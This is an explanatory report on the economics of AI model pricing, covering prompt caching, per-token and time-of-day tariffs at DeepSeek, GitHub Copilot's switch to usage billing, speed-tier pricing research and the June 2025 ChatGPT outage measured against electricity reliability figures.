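Customers rarely pay that much, because the lab can store its work on the repeated text, a practice called prompt caching. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million cached tokens for Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the normal input price. Since 90 per cent of the input is repeated text, the bill falls to $2.16.

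The same session costs more on a more capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's best model on general sale at $8 and $40. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 on 23 November.

| | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 new input tokens | $0.80 | $1.60 | $2.00 |
| 1.8 million cached input tokens | $0.36 | $0.36 | $1.80 |
| 50,000 output tokens | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
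| Total | $2.16 | $3.96 | $6.30 |
| Total without caching | $9.00 | $18.00 | $22.50 |

Astra's input and output prices are 25 per cent higher than Fable 5.2's, but its bill for this kind of work is 59 per cent higher. Most of the difference comes from cached tokens, for which OpenAI charges a dollar per million and Anthropic charges 20 cents.

Output makes up only 2.4 per cent of the tokens in this example, but 40 to 50 per cent of the cost. Real agents are similar. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that when a coding agent ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3, 90 to 94 per cent of its tokens were cached input. Output was less than 4 per cent of the tokens but at least half of the spending.

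The table leaves out some smaller charges. Anthropic charges 25 per cent more than the input price for text it stores for five minutes, and twice the input price for text it stores for an hour. Storing all the new text for five minutes would add 20 cents to the Opus bill. A programmer who goes to lunch at the end of the session and then asks one more question would pay about $1.00, instead of 4 cents, to have the model read the conversation again. Anthropic also charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and 10 per cent extra to keep processing in the United States. Many large customers negotiate discounts from the list price.

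### Why writing costs more than reading

A model can process all the tokens in a long prompt at once, in a single pass. It generates output one token at a time, with a separate pass for each, because each new token depends on those before it.

In DeepSeek's one-day figures, a server reading prompts processed about 73,700 tokens a second, while one writing answers produced about 14,800. But more than half of the input tokens came from the cache, so servers read new text only about twice as fast as they wrote.

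Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for output as for input on all their main models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, and Astra costs 100 times as much for each. OpenAI's own costs are unlikely to have exactly the same ratio for both models, so the price ratio is probably partly a convention. Other sellers' ratios vary more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found a median ratio of three among models on OpenRouter, with higher ratios for more capable models.

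The lab's cache stores the numbers that the model calculated while reading. Loading them avoids repeating the calculation, but they take up memory that other customers' requests could use. Wu and Deng (2026) add in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* that the cost of a token also depends on the length of the text, the type of chip and how many other requests the chip is handling. A list price averages over these differences, much as Chicago Edison's first price averaged over customers who were cheap and expensive to serve.

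### The token and the kilowatt-hour

In *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the token the basic economic unit of the AI age, as the kilowatt-hour was of the industrial age. They acknowledge in a footnote that tokens vary in usefulness and in how much information they carry.

A kilowatt-hour is a fixed amount of energy that any engineer can check a meter against, but the length of a token depends on the lab's tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces. *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, a guide by the software company eesel AI, reports that the tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 splits the same text into roughly 30 per cent more tokens than its predecessor did. At the same price per token, a customer pays roughly 30 per cent more to submit the same document.

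The lab also counts the tokens it bills for. American regulators set accuracy standards for electricity meters, and a customer who doubts a reading can ask for a test. An AI customer can count the tokens in a prompt and in the visible answer, but many models first write "thinking" tokens, which the lab charges for as output and often hides. When they are hidden, the customer can't check the lab's count.

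Electricity customers control how much useful work they get from each unit. A household that replaces a filament bulb with an LED gets the same light for a small fraction of the power, so the electricity company sells it less. In AI, the model plays the role of the bulb, and the seller owns it. A lab that trains its model to think for longer sells more tokens per question. Competition limits this, as does a shortage of chips, which gives a lab a reason to finish each job quickly. OpenAI advertises Astra as trained to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

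If tokens were as interchangeable as units of electricity, sellers would have to charge similar prices for them. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores, but handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. They suggest that the tests miss some differences in ability, or that buyers worry about privacy, reputation and support. Prices varied widely even among companies hosting the same open model. Faster hosts charged more, and some hosts may run a slightly reduced version of the model.

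### The price of a finished job

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for new input, cached input and output, so the example session would cost $1.08. But if Sol needed 38 steps to do what Opus did in 19, the agent would send 7.8 million tokens, nearly four times as many, because it resends the conversation at every step. The bill would then be $2.54, compared with $2.16 for Opus.

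Failed attempts have a similar effect. If the customer can tell when an attempt has failed and simply tries again, then on average:

cost of a finished job = cost of an attempt ÷ chance of success

If Sol succeeded 40 per cent of the time at $1.08 an attempt and Opus 90 per cent of the time at $2.16, a finished job would cost $2.70 with Sol and $2.40 with Opus. These success rates are invented. On an easy job, where both models nearly always succeed, Sol would cost half as much as Opus.

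*The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues made 336 comparisons between models on the same tasks. In about a third of them, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Asking a model the same question several times also produced quite different bills.

In the same paper, calls to Claude Sonnet 5 cost about a cent more on average with effort set to "high" than with the setting left blank, even though Anthropic's documentation gives "high" as the default.

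A company choosing a model therefore has to try each candidate on a sample of its own work, whereas an electricity customer with a choice of suppliers can simply compare prices.

### GitHub gives up its flat price

GitHub, a Microsoft company, sells Copilot, a programming assistant that lets users choose among several labs' models. Until June 2026 subscribers paid a monthly fee for an allowance of "premium requests". GitHub (2026) said in a post that a quick question and "a multi-hour autonomous coding session" could cost the user the same amount, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference in running costs and could no longer afford to. *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026) dates the post to 27 April.

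From 1 June, GitHub charged for tokens at each model's published API rates. Monthly fees stayed the same, but each now bought the same amount in credit: $10 for the Pro plan, $39 for Pro+, and $19 or $39 per user for companies. Companies could pool their employees' credit, and GitHub gave existing business customers extra credit for the first three months. Customers who ran out could pay for more, but could no longer continue on a cheaper model at no extra charge. At Opus 5.5's prices, $10 pays for between four and five sessions like the example.

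The subscription became a minimum payment, but GitHub kept a flat rate for code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types. These do not use up credit, which makes sense because nobody can type fast enough to run up a large bill for them.

A person can ask only so many questions in an hour, which used to protect the service from very heavy use. An agent can work all night, and one programmer can run several agents at once. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $10 a month each. Ninety of them use $4 of tokens a month, and the other 10 run agents that use $100 each. The company collects $1,000 and spends $1,360. It could break even by raising the fee to $13.60, but the light users could save money by buying their $4 of tokens elsewhere. If half of them left, the fee would have to rise to about $21.50, and more would leave.

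GitHub was limiting use before it changed the price. About a week earlier, it had stopped companies from signing up for the Business plan online. Neowin's *It's official* (2026) reports that it had also paused new sign-ups for the individual paid plans because use had grown so quickly. GitHub promised to loosen its usage limits once token billing began.

### The case for flat plans

The labs themselves still sell flat-rate plans, even for their most expensive models. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its subscriptions. Yotta Labs (2026) reports that OpenAI includes Astra in several ChatGPT plans, with a weekly or monthly cap on messages. The cap limits how much the lab can lose on any one subscriber, and most subscribers never reach it.

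Heavy users also cost a lab less than they cost a company that resells its models. Anthropic spends 15 cents on serving per dollar of revenue. At that rate, a subscriber who pays $20 and uses $60 of tokens at list prices costs the lab about $9, so it still makes money. A reseller that paid list prices would lose $40 on the same subscriber. The comparison is rough because the 15 cents is an average over all Anthropic's customers. GitHub probably pays less than list price, but it does not publish what it pays.

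Charging by the token can also discourage customers from asking extra questions, even when the lab has spare servers and answering would cost it almost nothing. Flat prices encourage people to experiment, and a manager can approve a fixed monthly fee more easily than a bill that depends on how many steps an agent takes.

Internet access is the best precedent for flat pricing. In December 1996 America Online, then the largest American internet service, replaced its hourly charges with a flat $19.95 a month. Members stayed online so much longer that others got busy signals, and the company had to offer refunds. But it kept the flat price, which became normal for home internet access. The precedent is weaker for agents, because their use isn't limited by the hours a household can spend online.

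Flat plans therefore suit people who type questions to an AI, while usage charges suit companies that run agents. OpenAI already bills some large business customers by the token, with separate rates for input, cached input and output.

### A thousandfold fall

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, reports that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. According to the working paper that preceded it, Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on an index that combines eight tests, then found the lowest input price in each group on each date. After two years, the price of a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 was a thousandth of what it had been.

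asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes the article's explanation. Developers learned to get the same ability from smaller models, which need less computing per question. Chips and the software that runs them improved, and competition forced sellers to pass on the savings. Insull's price, by comparison, fell about eightfold in 17 years.

The thousandfold figure is for the best deal on the market, which many customers do not buy. It is also based on test scores, so it overstates the fall in price if small models do better on tests than in real work. Epoch AI, using a similar method on six tests, found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. It warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not continue.

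Statisticians usually measure price changes across a market by following the same products over time. That works badly for AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic was still selling Opus 5 at its old price of $5 per million input tokens, alongside Opus 5.5 at $4. A price index that followed each model separately would show no change, even though customers could buy a newer model for 20 per cent less.

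*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared this method with one that adjusts for quality. It estimated each model's ability from its test scores, then used 21,024 posted prices to calculate how the price of a fixed level of ability changed each month. Zhang and colleagues made a similar adjustment but gave more weight to the models that customers used most.

| Source | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
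|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Two years | About 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price of a given quality, weighted by use | February 2024 – October 2026 | About 70% |
| Zhu | Posted price of a given quality | January 2025 – July 2026 | About 40% |
| Zhu | Posted price of the same model | January 2025 – July 2026 | About 7% |

Zhu's estimate of 40 per cent is uncertain, with a range of 10 to 59 per cent. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when developers released cheap new models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. He found no fall between January and July 2026. The best models have sometimes become more expensive. Yotta Labs notes that Astra went on sale in September 2026 at twice the price of OpenAI's previous flagship.

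All these measures leave out caching, which matters most for agents. Zhu assumes three input tokens for every output token, which gives Opus 5.5 an average price of $8 per million tokens. The coding session above has 40 input tokens, most of them cached, for every output token, and its average price is $1.05 per million.

Some price cuts therefore do not show up in these figures. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it kept the input and output prices but cut the price of cached tokens from $1 to 25 cents. That alone would have reduced the cost of the example session by 21 per cent, from $6.30 to $4.95. Agents' costs per token have probably fallen faster than the indexes have.

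The price of a finished task is harder to establish. Zhu could not show that it had fallen, but he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. He cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but his data covered too few of the same models to test it.

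### Why bills rose anyway

Customers used the lower prices to buy better models. Between January and December 2025, according to the passages asator quotes, the median score of the models handling OpenRouter's traffic rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the test index. The average price customers paid hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues put it at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025, before caching discounts.

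Meanwhile, weekly token use on OpenRouter rose about 68-fold, from 0.4 trillion in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to He and colleagues, who attribute the growth to agents. If the average price stayed roughly level, spending must have grown almost as fast as volume. Lower prices for existing uses explain only a small part of that growth, because Demirer and colleagues estimate that a price cut raises short-run use only slightly more than enough to keep spending from falling. Better models brought in new kinds of work, such as long programming jobs, which need millions of tokens each.

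The increase extends beyond one marketplace. In excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript* of a podcast, the analyst Azeem Azhar puts spending on AI at $110 billion over 12 months, with an annual rate of $175 billion in June 2026. His total includes what the labs pay cloud companies for training, so it is larger than customers' bills.

Anthropic's results show the same pattern in a single company. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, despite the $600 million it lost to price cuts and discounts. Insull cut prices to fill idle generators, but Anthropic was already short of capacity.

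## DeepSeek's off-peak discount: paying by the hour and by speed

Most AI companies charge the same for a token at noon as at midnight. Many electricity companies use a time-of-use tariff, charging more per unit when demand is high, as Insull's chief electrician suggested in 1897. DeepSeek has used this kind of pricing twice. In 2025 it cut its prices at night, and since August 2026 it has charged double during Chinese office hours.

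### The night discount of 2025

The discount started on 26 February 2025 and applied from 12:30 a.m. to 8:30 a.m. Beijing time. Bloomberg (2025) reported that DeepSeek wanted to reduce spikes in demand for its API. The company had been struggling to keep up with new customers and had let them buy credit again only the day before.

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page from that period lists a discount of 50 per cent on V3 and 75 per cent on the reasoning model R1. R1 normally cost about twice as much as V3, so at night both models cost 13.5 cents per million new input tokens and 55 cents per million output tokens.

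Even at the off-peak price, a busy server earned more than its rent. By DeepSeek's own figures, a server generating output at full capacity would bring in $29 an hour, against $16 in rent. Ignoring input tokens, it had to run at a little over half capacity to break even.

DeepSeek priced each request by when it finished. An answer that started at 8:25 a.m., during the discount, and ended at 8:35 cost the full rate, so customers could pay more because the service was slow. A time-of-use electricity meter would split the usage between the two periods.

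DeepSeek ended the discount at 16:00 UTC on 5 September 2025, as it had announced when it released its V3.1 model (DeepSeek, 2025). That was midnight in Beijing, half an hour before the next discount period would have begun.

### Why the peak matters

A lab pays for its chips whether they are busy or idle, so it wants only enough for the busiest hour. According to Pandaily, DeepSeek's use peaked at 278 servers on 27–28 February 2025, compared with the average of about 227. That is a load factor of 82 per cent, about twice Chicago Edison's in 1908. The discount was only in its third day, so we can't tell from this figure whether customers had moved work to off-peak hours.

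The load factor is so high partly because DeepSeek moved some servers to research and training at night. By day it ran inference on all of them, according to its account, which Atlas Cloud reproduces. If it had kept all 278 servers for customers around the clock, the rent for inference would have been $106,752 a day instead of $87,072. DeepSeek gained from a night sale only if the sale was worth more than the research it displaced, or if the sale moved a customer out of the busy afternoon.

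A lab can't store answers ahead of demand, because it can't write them before it knows the questions. Prompt caching saves some of the work of processing a prompt, but not the work of generating the answer. But some customers can wait, as Insull's ice makers could. A company that wants a model to sort a year of complaints rarely minds whether the job finishes at 6 p.m. or 6 a.m.

Labs can also sell their night-time capacity to customers abroad, since an answer crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second. In summer, DeepSeek's discount ran from 12:30 p.m. to 8:30 p.m. New York time, so Americans got it during their working afternoon. Some Western companies will not send their data to China, which limits how much night-time capacity DeepSeek can sell this way.

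### The peak price of 2026

DeepSeek's flat pricing lasted less than a year. At the end of June, Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that the company would charge extra at busy times. The planned peak price for V4-Pro was $1.77 per million output tokens, about double the ordinary price. DeepSeek had set off China's AI price war in May by making a 75 per cent discount on its V4 models permanent.

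The final increase was much larger. DeepSeek (2026) released the official version of V4-Pro on 13 August and introduced new prices three days later. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) puts the peak, by Beijing clocks, at the three hours before noon and the four hours after 2 p.m. V4-Pro's output price rose from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27 yuan at peak and 13.5 yuan at other times.

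APIYI (2026), which resells access to models, pointed out that even the off-peak rate was higher than the old price. Output from the smaller V4-Flash rose from 28 cents per million tokens to 66 cents off-peak. The increases brought DeepSeek's prices closer to those of its main rivals (Fortune, 2026).

The 1,100 per cent rise applied only to cached input, so total bills rose less. On V4-Pro, the example coding session (200,000 new input tokens, 1.8 million cached and 50,000 of output) would have cost 0.95 yuan, or about 14 cents, before the change. Afterwards it cost 3.69 yuan at peak, roughly four times as much, and 1.85 yuan off-peak, roughly twice as much.

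DeepSeek soon reduced its peak hours. It made weekends off-peak from 23 August, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, and added Chinese public holidays in September (金融界's *DeepSeek发布API峰谷时间说明* (2026)). That left 35 peak hours in an ordinary 168-hour week. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) replaced V4-Flash with the cheaper V4.1-Flash but kept the two rates "to balance demand". Both rates still applied on 19 October, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

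| Tariff | Model | Output price, expensive hours | Output price, cheap hours | Share of week at the cheap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–September 2025 | V3 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 33% |
| February–September 2025 | R1 | $2.19 | $0.55 | 33% |
| From late August 2026 | V4-Flash | $1.32 | $0.66 | 79% |
| From late August 2026 | V4-Pro | $3.96 | $1.98 | 79% |
| From 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | $1.20 | $0.60 | 79% |

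DeepSeek's first tariff was meant to shift use to the quietest third of the week, while the second is meant to discourage use in the busiest fifth. The second approach makes more sense for a company short of chips.

Few other sellers seem to vary their prices by time of day. LiteLLM, a program that tracks what companies spend on AI, now supports such prices, but DeepSeek is the only example in its *Off-Peak Pricing* guide. Customers can avoid DeepSeek's peak rate without shifting work to off-peak hours, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and other companies can host them. Yotta Labs sells V4-Flash and V4-Pro at one price all day. APIYI charges the peak rate at all hours, which gives customers a predictable price and lets APIYI keep the difference during off-peak hours.

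### How one server answers many people

A generator has a fixed maximum output, but a lab's server can take on more requests, within limits, by answering each one more slowly.

Engineers call the reading stage of a request prefill and the writing stage decode. Prefill also produces the first token of the answer, so customers measure both time to first token and tokens per second. The first is the delay between sending a request and seeing the answer begin, including any time in a queue. The second is how fast the rest of the answer arrives.

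total wait ≈ time to first token + (output tokens ÷ tokens per second)

If the first token takes 2 seconds and the rest arrive at 25 a second, a 500-token answer takes 22 seconds. People read about five tokens a second, so a faster answer does little for a reader. Speed matters more to a coding agent, which can't start its next step until the model finishes the current one.

In decode, the chips have to load the model's weights from memory for every pass, and this takes about as long for one request as for fifty. Servers therefore use batching, which means writing the next token of many answers in the same pass. Each request also has its own stored conversation to load, so a larger batch makes each pass longer. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, express the time for a request as:

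time = (a·x² + b·x + c) + y·(d + e·B + f·B·x)

Here x is the number of input tokens, y the number of output tokens and B the number of requests in the batch. The first bracket is prefill and the second is the time to write each token. The letters a to f depend on the chip, and d is mostly the time spent loading the weights.

Suppose loading the weights takes 20 milliseconds, each request adds half a millisecond, and the server costs $16 an hour.

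| Requests in the batch | Time per pass | Each user's speed | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 ms | 49 tokens a second | $91 |
| 10 | 25 ms | 40 tokens a second | $11 |
| 40 | 40 ms | 25 tokens a second | $4.44 |
| 160 | 100 ms | 10 tokens a second | $2.78 |

Going from one request to ten cuts the cost by 88 per cent and slows each user only a little. Going from 40 to 160 saves another 37 per cent, but each answer takes two and a half times as long to write. (DeepSeek's real costs are far lower than these, because it splits its model across many servers and batches hundreds of requests on each.)

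Batching also explains why quiet hours are wasteful. A server handling 10 requests at night costs four times as much per token as it does handling 160 in the afternoon. At peak times, a lab can run larger batches and answer more slowly before it turns anyone away. An electricity company can similarly dim the lights by lowering the voltage, but it can lower the voltage by only a few per cent.

Reading a long prompt can also delay the answers a server is already writing. Wu and Deng describe two remedies. One system splits long prompts into chunks and reads them while it continues writing answers, and another uses separate machines for reading and writing. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from the research group LMSYS, describes a test of the second method on 12 servers, each with eight H100 chips. With 2,000-token prompts, each reading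 server processed 52,300 tokens a second and each writing server produced 22,300. LMSYS put the cost at 20 cents per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price.

### Charging for speed

Large batches are cheaper but slower, so a seller can offer the same model at several speeds and prices. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* page lists three prices for a million output tokens: $3.96 in real time, $2.97 for "async" requests, and $1.98 if the customer will wait up to 24 hours. The highest and lowest prices equal DeepSeek's own peak and off-peak rates, so customers save as much by accepting the 24-hour delay as by using DeepSeek off-peak.

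OpenAI began selling batch processing with delayed results at half price in 2024, and Anthropic followed that year. This resembles the interruptible contracts that give some factories cheaper electricity if they agree to switch off when the grid is short of power.

Batch prices do not suit agents. Each step of the example coding session depends on the one before, so on a 24-hour tier its 19 steps could take 19 days. An agent can use an off-peak rate because it runs at normal speed once the cheap period starts. Batches work best for thousands of independent questions.

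Customers can pay more for speed. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, charging six times the standard price for answers up to two and a half times as fast. The example session's 50,000 output tokens take 33 minutes to write at 25 tokens a second, and 13 minutes at two and a half times that speed. If Anthropic charged the same multiple for Opus 5.5, the session would cost about $13 instead of $2.16. The higher price is worth paying when a programmer who earns $60 an hour would otherwise sit waiting, but not when an agent is working overnight.

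Cloud companies also sell speed. McDougall and Sankaralingam mention a priority tier on Amazon's Bedrock service and "provisioned throughput" from Google and Microsoft, which reserves capacity for one customer. The customer pays for that capacity even when it is idle, as with the capacity charge in a two-part tariff. The paper also cites Nvidia's $20 billion licensing deal with Groq, whose chips keep the model in very fast memory, as a sign of how much buyers will pay for quick answers.

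### Limits when capacity is short

Sellers also ration their service directly. On 8 September 2026 DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page set a limit of 500 simultaneous requests for each V4-Pro customer and 2,500 for V4-Flash. How much work this allows depends on how long each request takes:

requests per minute = simultaneous requests × 60 ÷ seconds per request

A V4-Pro customer can run 500 requests at once. If each request takes 30 seconds, the customer can complete 1,000 a minute, but if crowded servers slow each request to 60 seconds, the customer can complete only 500. A household's main fuse also caps how much power it can draw at once, but the amount of electricity the household can use in an hour doesn't fall when demand is high.

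A higher price lets customers decide which work can wait, while a usage limit applies equally to urgent and trivial work. But a higher price doesn't affect customers on a flat monthly plan, so in early 2026 Anthropic tightened their usage limits at peak hours. DeepSeek later varied its prices by time of day instead.

### What two speeds are worth to the seller

McDougall and Sankaralingam, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out how a seller should price speed when it can't see which customers are in a hurry. Each buyer in their model has three traits that only the buyer knows: how much a good answer is worth, how many tasks there are, and how much delay matters. The quality of one answer to the buyer is:

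quality = x^α × y^β × (longest tolerable wait − actual wait)^γ

The exponents α and β measure how much the buyer gains from longer inputs and outputs, and γ measures impatience. Suppose a buyer will wait up to 30 seconds. An answer that takes 20 seconds leaves half as much time to spare as one that takes 10. The slower answer is worth 7 per cent less to the most patient buyers in the calculations (γ = 0.10) and 27 per cent less to the least patient (γ = 0.45).

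The seller rents out a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips for $18.32 an hour and one with eight newer B200s for $30.32. The researchers fitted their formula for the time per pass to the speed of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on each server. The B200 server costs 66 per cent more per hour but needs about a third less time for the part of each pass that does not depend on batch size, so that part costs about 13 per cent more per token.

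Their main theorem is that the seller can set two prices at which each buyer picks the server meant for them, provided impatient buyers gain more from the faster server than patient ones do. Impatient buyers should gain more because they care more about each second saved and prefer small batches, where the faster chip has its biggest lead. The condition held in 87 of the 105 combinations of assumptions the researchers tried. Most failures came where buyers valued the work so little that chip costs left almost nothing to gain.

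The best-known result is that two tiers earn 26 to 66 per cent more profit than the best single tier. This estimate uses one set of assumptions about buyers (α of 0.30, β of 0.20, and a value of 50 to 100 millionths of a dollar per unit of quality).

| Longest wait buyers tolerate | Best single server | Profit from two tiers, compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | H100 | –20% |
| 30 seconds | B200 | +26% |
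| 50 seconds | B200 | +37% |
| 80 seconds | B200 | +52% |
| 100 seconds | B200 | +66% |

When buyers will wait only 10 seconds, the seller does better with the H100 alone. The gain from two tiers also shrinks when answers are worth much more than the chips that produce them. When buyers valued quality ten times as highly, two tiers earned less than one at most waiting times and at best 1.5 per cent more, because nearly everyone might as well use the faster chip. Anthropic, whose serving costs are a small share of its revenue, is probably closer to this case. A company that hosts open models and competes on price is closer to the case where buyers value quality less. The researchers suggest that chips built for quick answers might make two tiers worthwhile for high-value work too, since the B200 is only modestly faster than the H100.

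The model also implies that the best price per task is the same for large and small customers, which fits the labs' published token prices. Anthropic's discounts for guaranteed purchases are an exception. A guarantee reduces the risk of renting chips years ahead, a risk the model doesn't include.

The paper also assumes that the seller is a monopolist, although the researchers expect competition to change the prices more than the choice of tiers. It assumes that buyers in a hurry are no more likely than others to value the work highly, which seems doubtful for, say, a bank's trading desk. Because it also assumes no queues or limits on capacity, the paper gives a reason to charge more for a fast answer than for a slow one, but not to charge more at 3 p.m. than at 3 a.m.

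## The ChatGPT outage of June 2025

A lab that is short of servers can answer more slowly, charge more at busy times or limit each customer's use. But on 10 June 2025 OpenAI lost contact with so many servers at once that, at the worst point, about 35 per cent of requests to ChatGPT and 25 per cent of requests to the API failed.

### Fifteen hours

According to a report on OpenAI's status page, the outage began when a daily operating system update restarted the program that manages a server's network connections. That program conflicted with another networking program, and the conflict deleted the servers' routes, which tell them where to send data. The chips still worked, but requests could no longer reach them.

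| California | London | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:36 p.m., 9 June | 7:36 a.m., 10 June | Servers start to lose their connections, and alerts go off |
| 1:45 a.m. | 9:45 a.m. | About 5 per cent of requests are failing |
| 2:00 a.m. | 10:00 a.m. | Engineers start reinstalling software, and the worst six hours begin |
| 6:49 a.m. | 2:49 p.m. | An automatic tool starts restarting the remaining servers |
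| 8:00 a.m. | 4:00 p.m. | Most capacity is back |
| 9:40 a.m. | 5:40 p.m. | All the main API models work |
| 12:30 p.m. | 8:30 p.m. | The API recovers fully |
| 3:00 p.m. | 11:00 p.m. | OpenAI declares every service restored |

OpenAI did not explain why the errors got worse after repairs had started. Part of the reason is probably that demand rose while capacity was still missing, since Europe was at work and the eastern United States was waking up.

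Engineers normally repair remote servers over the network, but these servers had lost their network connections. OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly, which it said lengthened the outage. Afterwards it turned off automatic daily updates on these servers and changed their settings so that the two programs would no longer conflict. It also began checking its other servers for similar risks and planned regular recovery drills.

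Grid operators keep enough spare generation to survive suddenly losing their largest power station, which works because power stations usually break down one at a time. OpenAI's servers ran the same software and updated it automatically, so one mistake disabled many of them at once, and a modest reserve would not have covered the loss.

### What customers could do meanwhile

A London journalist for Tom's Guide (2025) asked ChatGPT what was causing the outage and got only a pulsating dot. Other users saw error messages, and OpenAI's status page listed 21 affected parts of ChatGPT. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that some people could get through intermittently. Voice mode was the last feature to recover. IsDown's *Elevated error rates* (2025), which copies the status notices, shows that it was still producing errors at 3:32 p.m. in California, half an hour after OpenAI's later stated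 time for full recovery.

Unlike a household in a power cut, a ChatGPT user could try again. If each attempt had failed independently 35 per cent of the time, about 4 per cent of users would have failed three times in a row. But retrying adds to demand when capacity is short. If everyone had kept trying until they got an answer, OpenAI would have received about 54 per cent more requests than usual.

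Coding agents are more fragile, because one failed step can stop the whole job. With a quarter of API requests failing, an agent that needed 19 steps and never retried would have finished 0.4 per cent of the time. With up to three attempts at each step, it would have finished 74 per cent of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so some customers would have done much better and others much worse.

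The outage affected customers of companies that had built OpenAI's models into their own products. The software company Prepr, for example, opened an outage notice roughly six hours after the fault began and closed it the next morning, 19 hours and 51 minutes later. In its closing message, copied in Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025), the company linked the return of its AI features to the end of OpenAI's problems, so Prepr seems to have waited for OpenAI instead of switching to another lab.

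Nobody has published a count of how many customers moved to competitors that day. An individual could open Claude or Gemini in another browser tab, but a company needed a second model that it had already tested, or software that switched to one automatically. Competitors also needed spare servers to handle the extra demand. A few days later, Karpathy spoke of an "intelligence brownout" in which people could not work, which suggests that many did not switch.

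### Minutes without power

Electricity companies measure reliability with the System Average Interruption Duration Index, or SAIDI, the average number of minutes a customer goes without power in a year. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *2025 Reliability Report* (2026) compiles SAIDI from figures that companies in the state must file annually.

SAIDI = sum of (customers affected × minutes without power) ÷ customers served

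Suppose a company serves 1,000 customers. A fallen branch cuts off 200 of them for 90 minutes, and a broken transformer cuts off ten for 600 minutes. The outages total 24,000 customer-minutes, which divided by 1,000 customers gives a SAIDI of 24 minutes, although most customers never lost power.

The latest national figures, for 2024, show an average of 611.3 minutes (10.2 hours) without power, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*. Without major events, the average was 126 minutes. Storms explain most of the change from year to year, since the 2023 average was 342 minutes in total but 118 without major events. EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) gives a slightly higher 2024 total of about 11 hours and attributes 80 per cent of it to major events such as Hurricanes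 Beryl, Helene and Milton.

The average also varies widely by place. Customers in Washington, D.C. lost power for 33 minutes in 2024, while customers in South Carolina, which Helene hit hard, lost it for more than 52 hours.

OpenAI's outage can be measured roughly in the same unit by counting failed requests instead of disconnected customers. If 35 per cent of ChatGPT requests had failed throughout the worst six hours, the average user would have lost 360 × 0.35 = 126 minutes. The average American electricity customer lost the same amount in the whole of 2024, excluding major events. The estimate overstates the loss in those six hours, because 35 per cent was the peak failure rate, but it leaves out the lower error rates before and after.

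Many utilities classify a day as a major event when its SAIDI exceeds a threshold based on the previous five years. A lab that used the same method could probably have excluded 10 June from its ordinary reliability record, which would then have looked much better.

### Hours lost by AI services

Labs publish uptime, the percentage of time that a service works, and it converts easily into hours:

hours lost in a year = (100 − uptime) ÷ 100 × 8,760

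An uptime of 99.9 per cent means 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and 99.5 per cent means 43.8. On 26 August 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed uptime over the previous 90 days for each of its services. The most recent percentages available from OpenAI (2026) cover December 2025 to March 2026. In *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, Zahn (2026) counted eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude in the 90 days to 4 September.

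| Service | Period | Uptime | Hours lost at that rate in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs | December 2025 – March 2026 | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| US electricity, without major events | 2024 | 99.98% | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 – March 2026 | 99.91% | 7.9 |
| US electricity, with major events | 2024 | 99.88% | 10.2 |
| ChatGPT (Zahn) | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.63% | 32 |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 47 |
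| Claude Code | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.38% | 54 |
| Claude's website and apps | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 56 |

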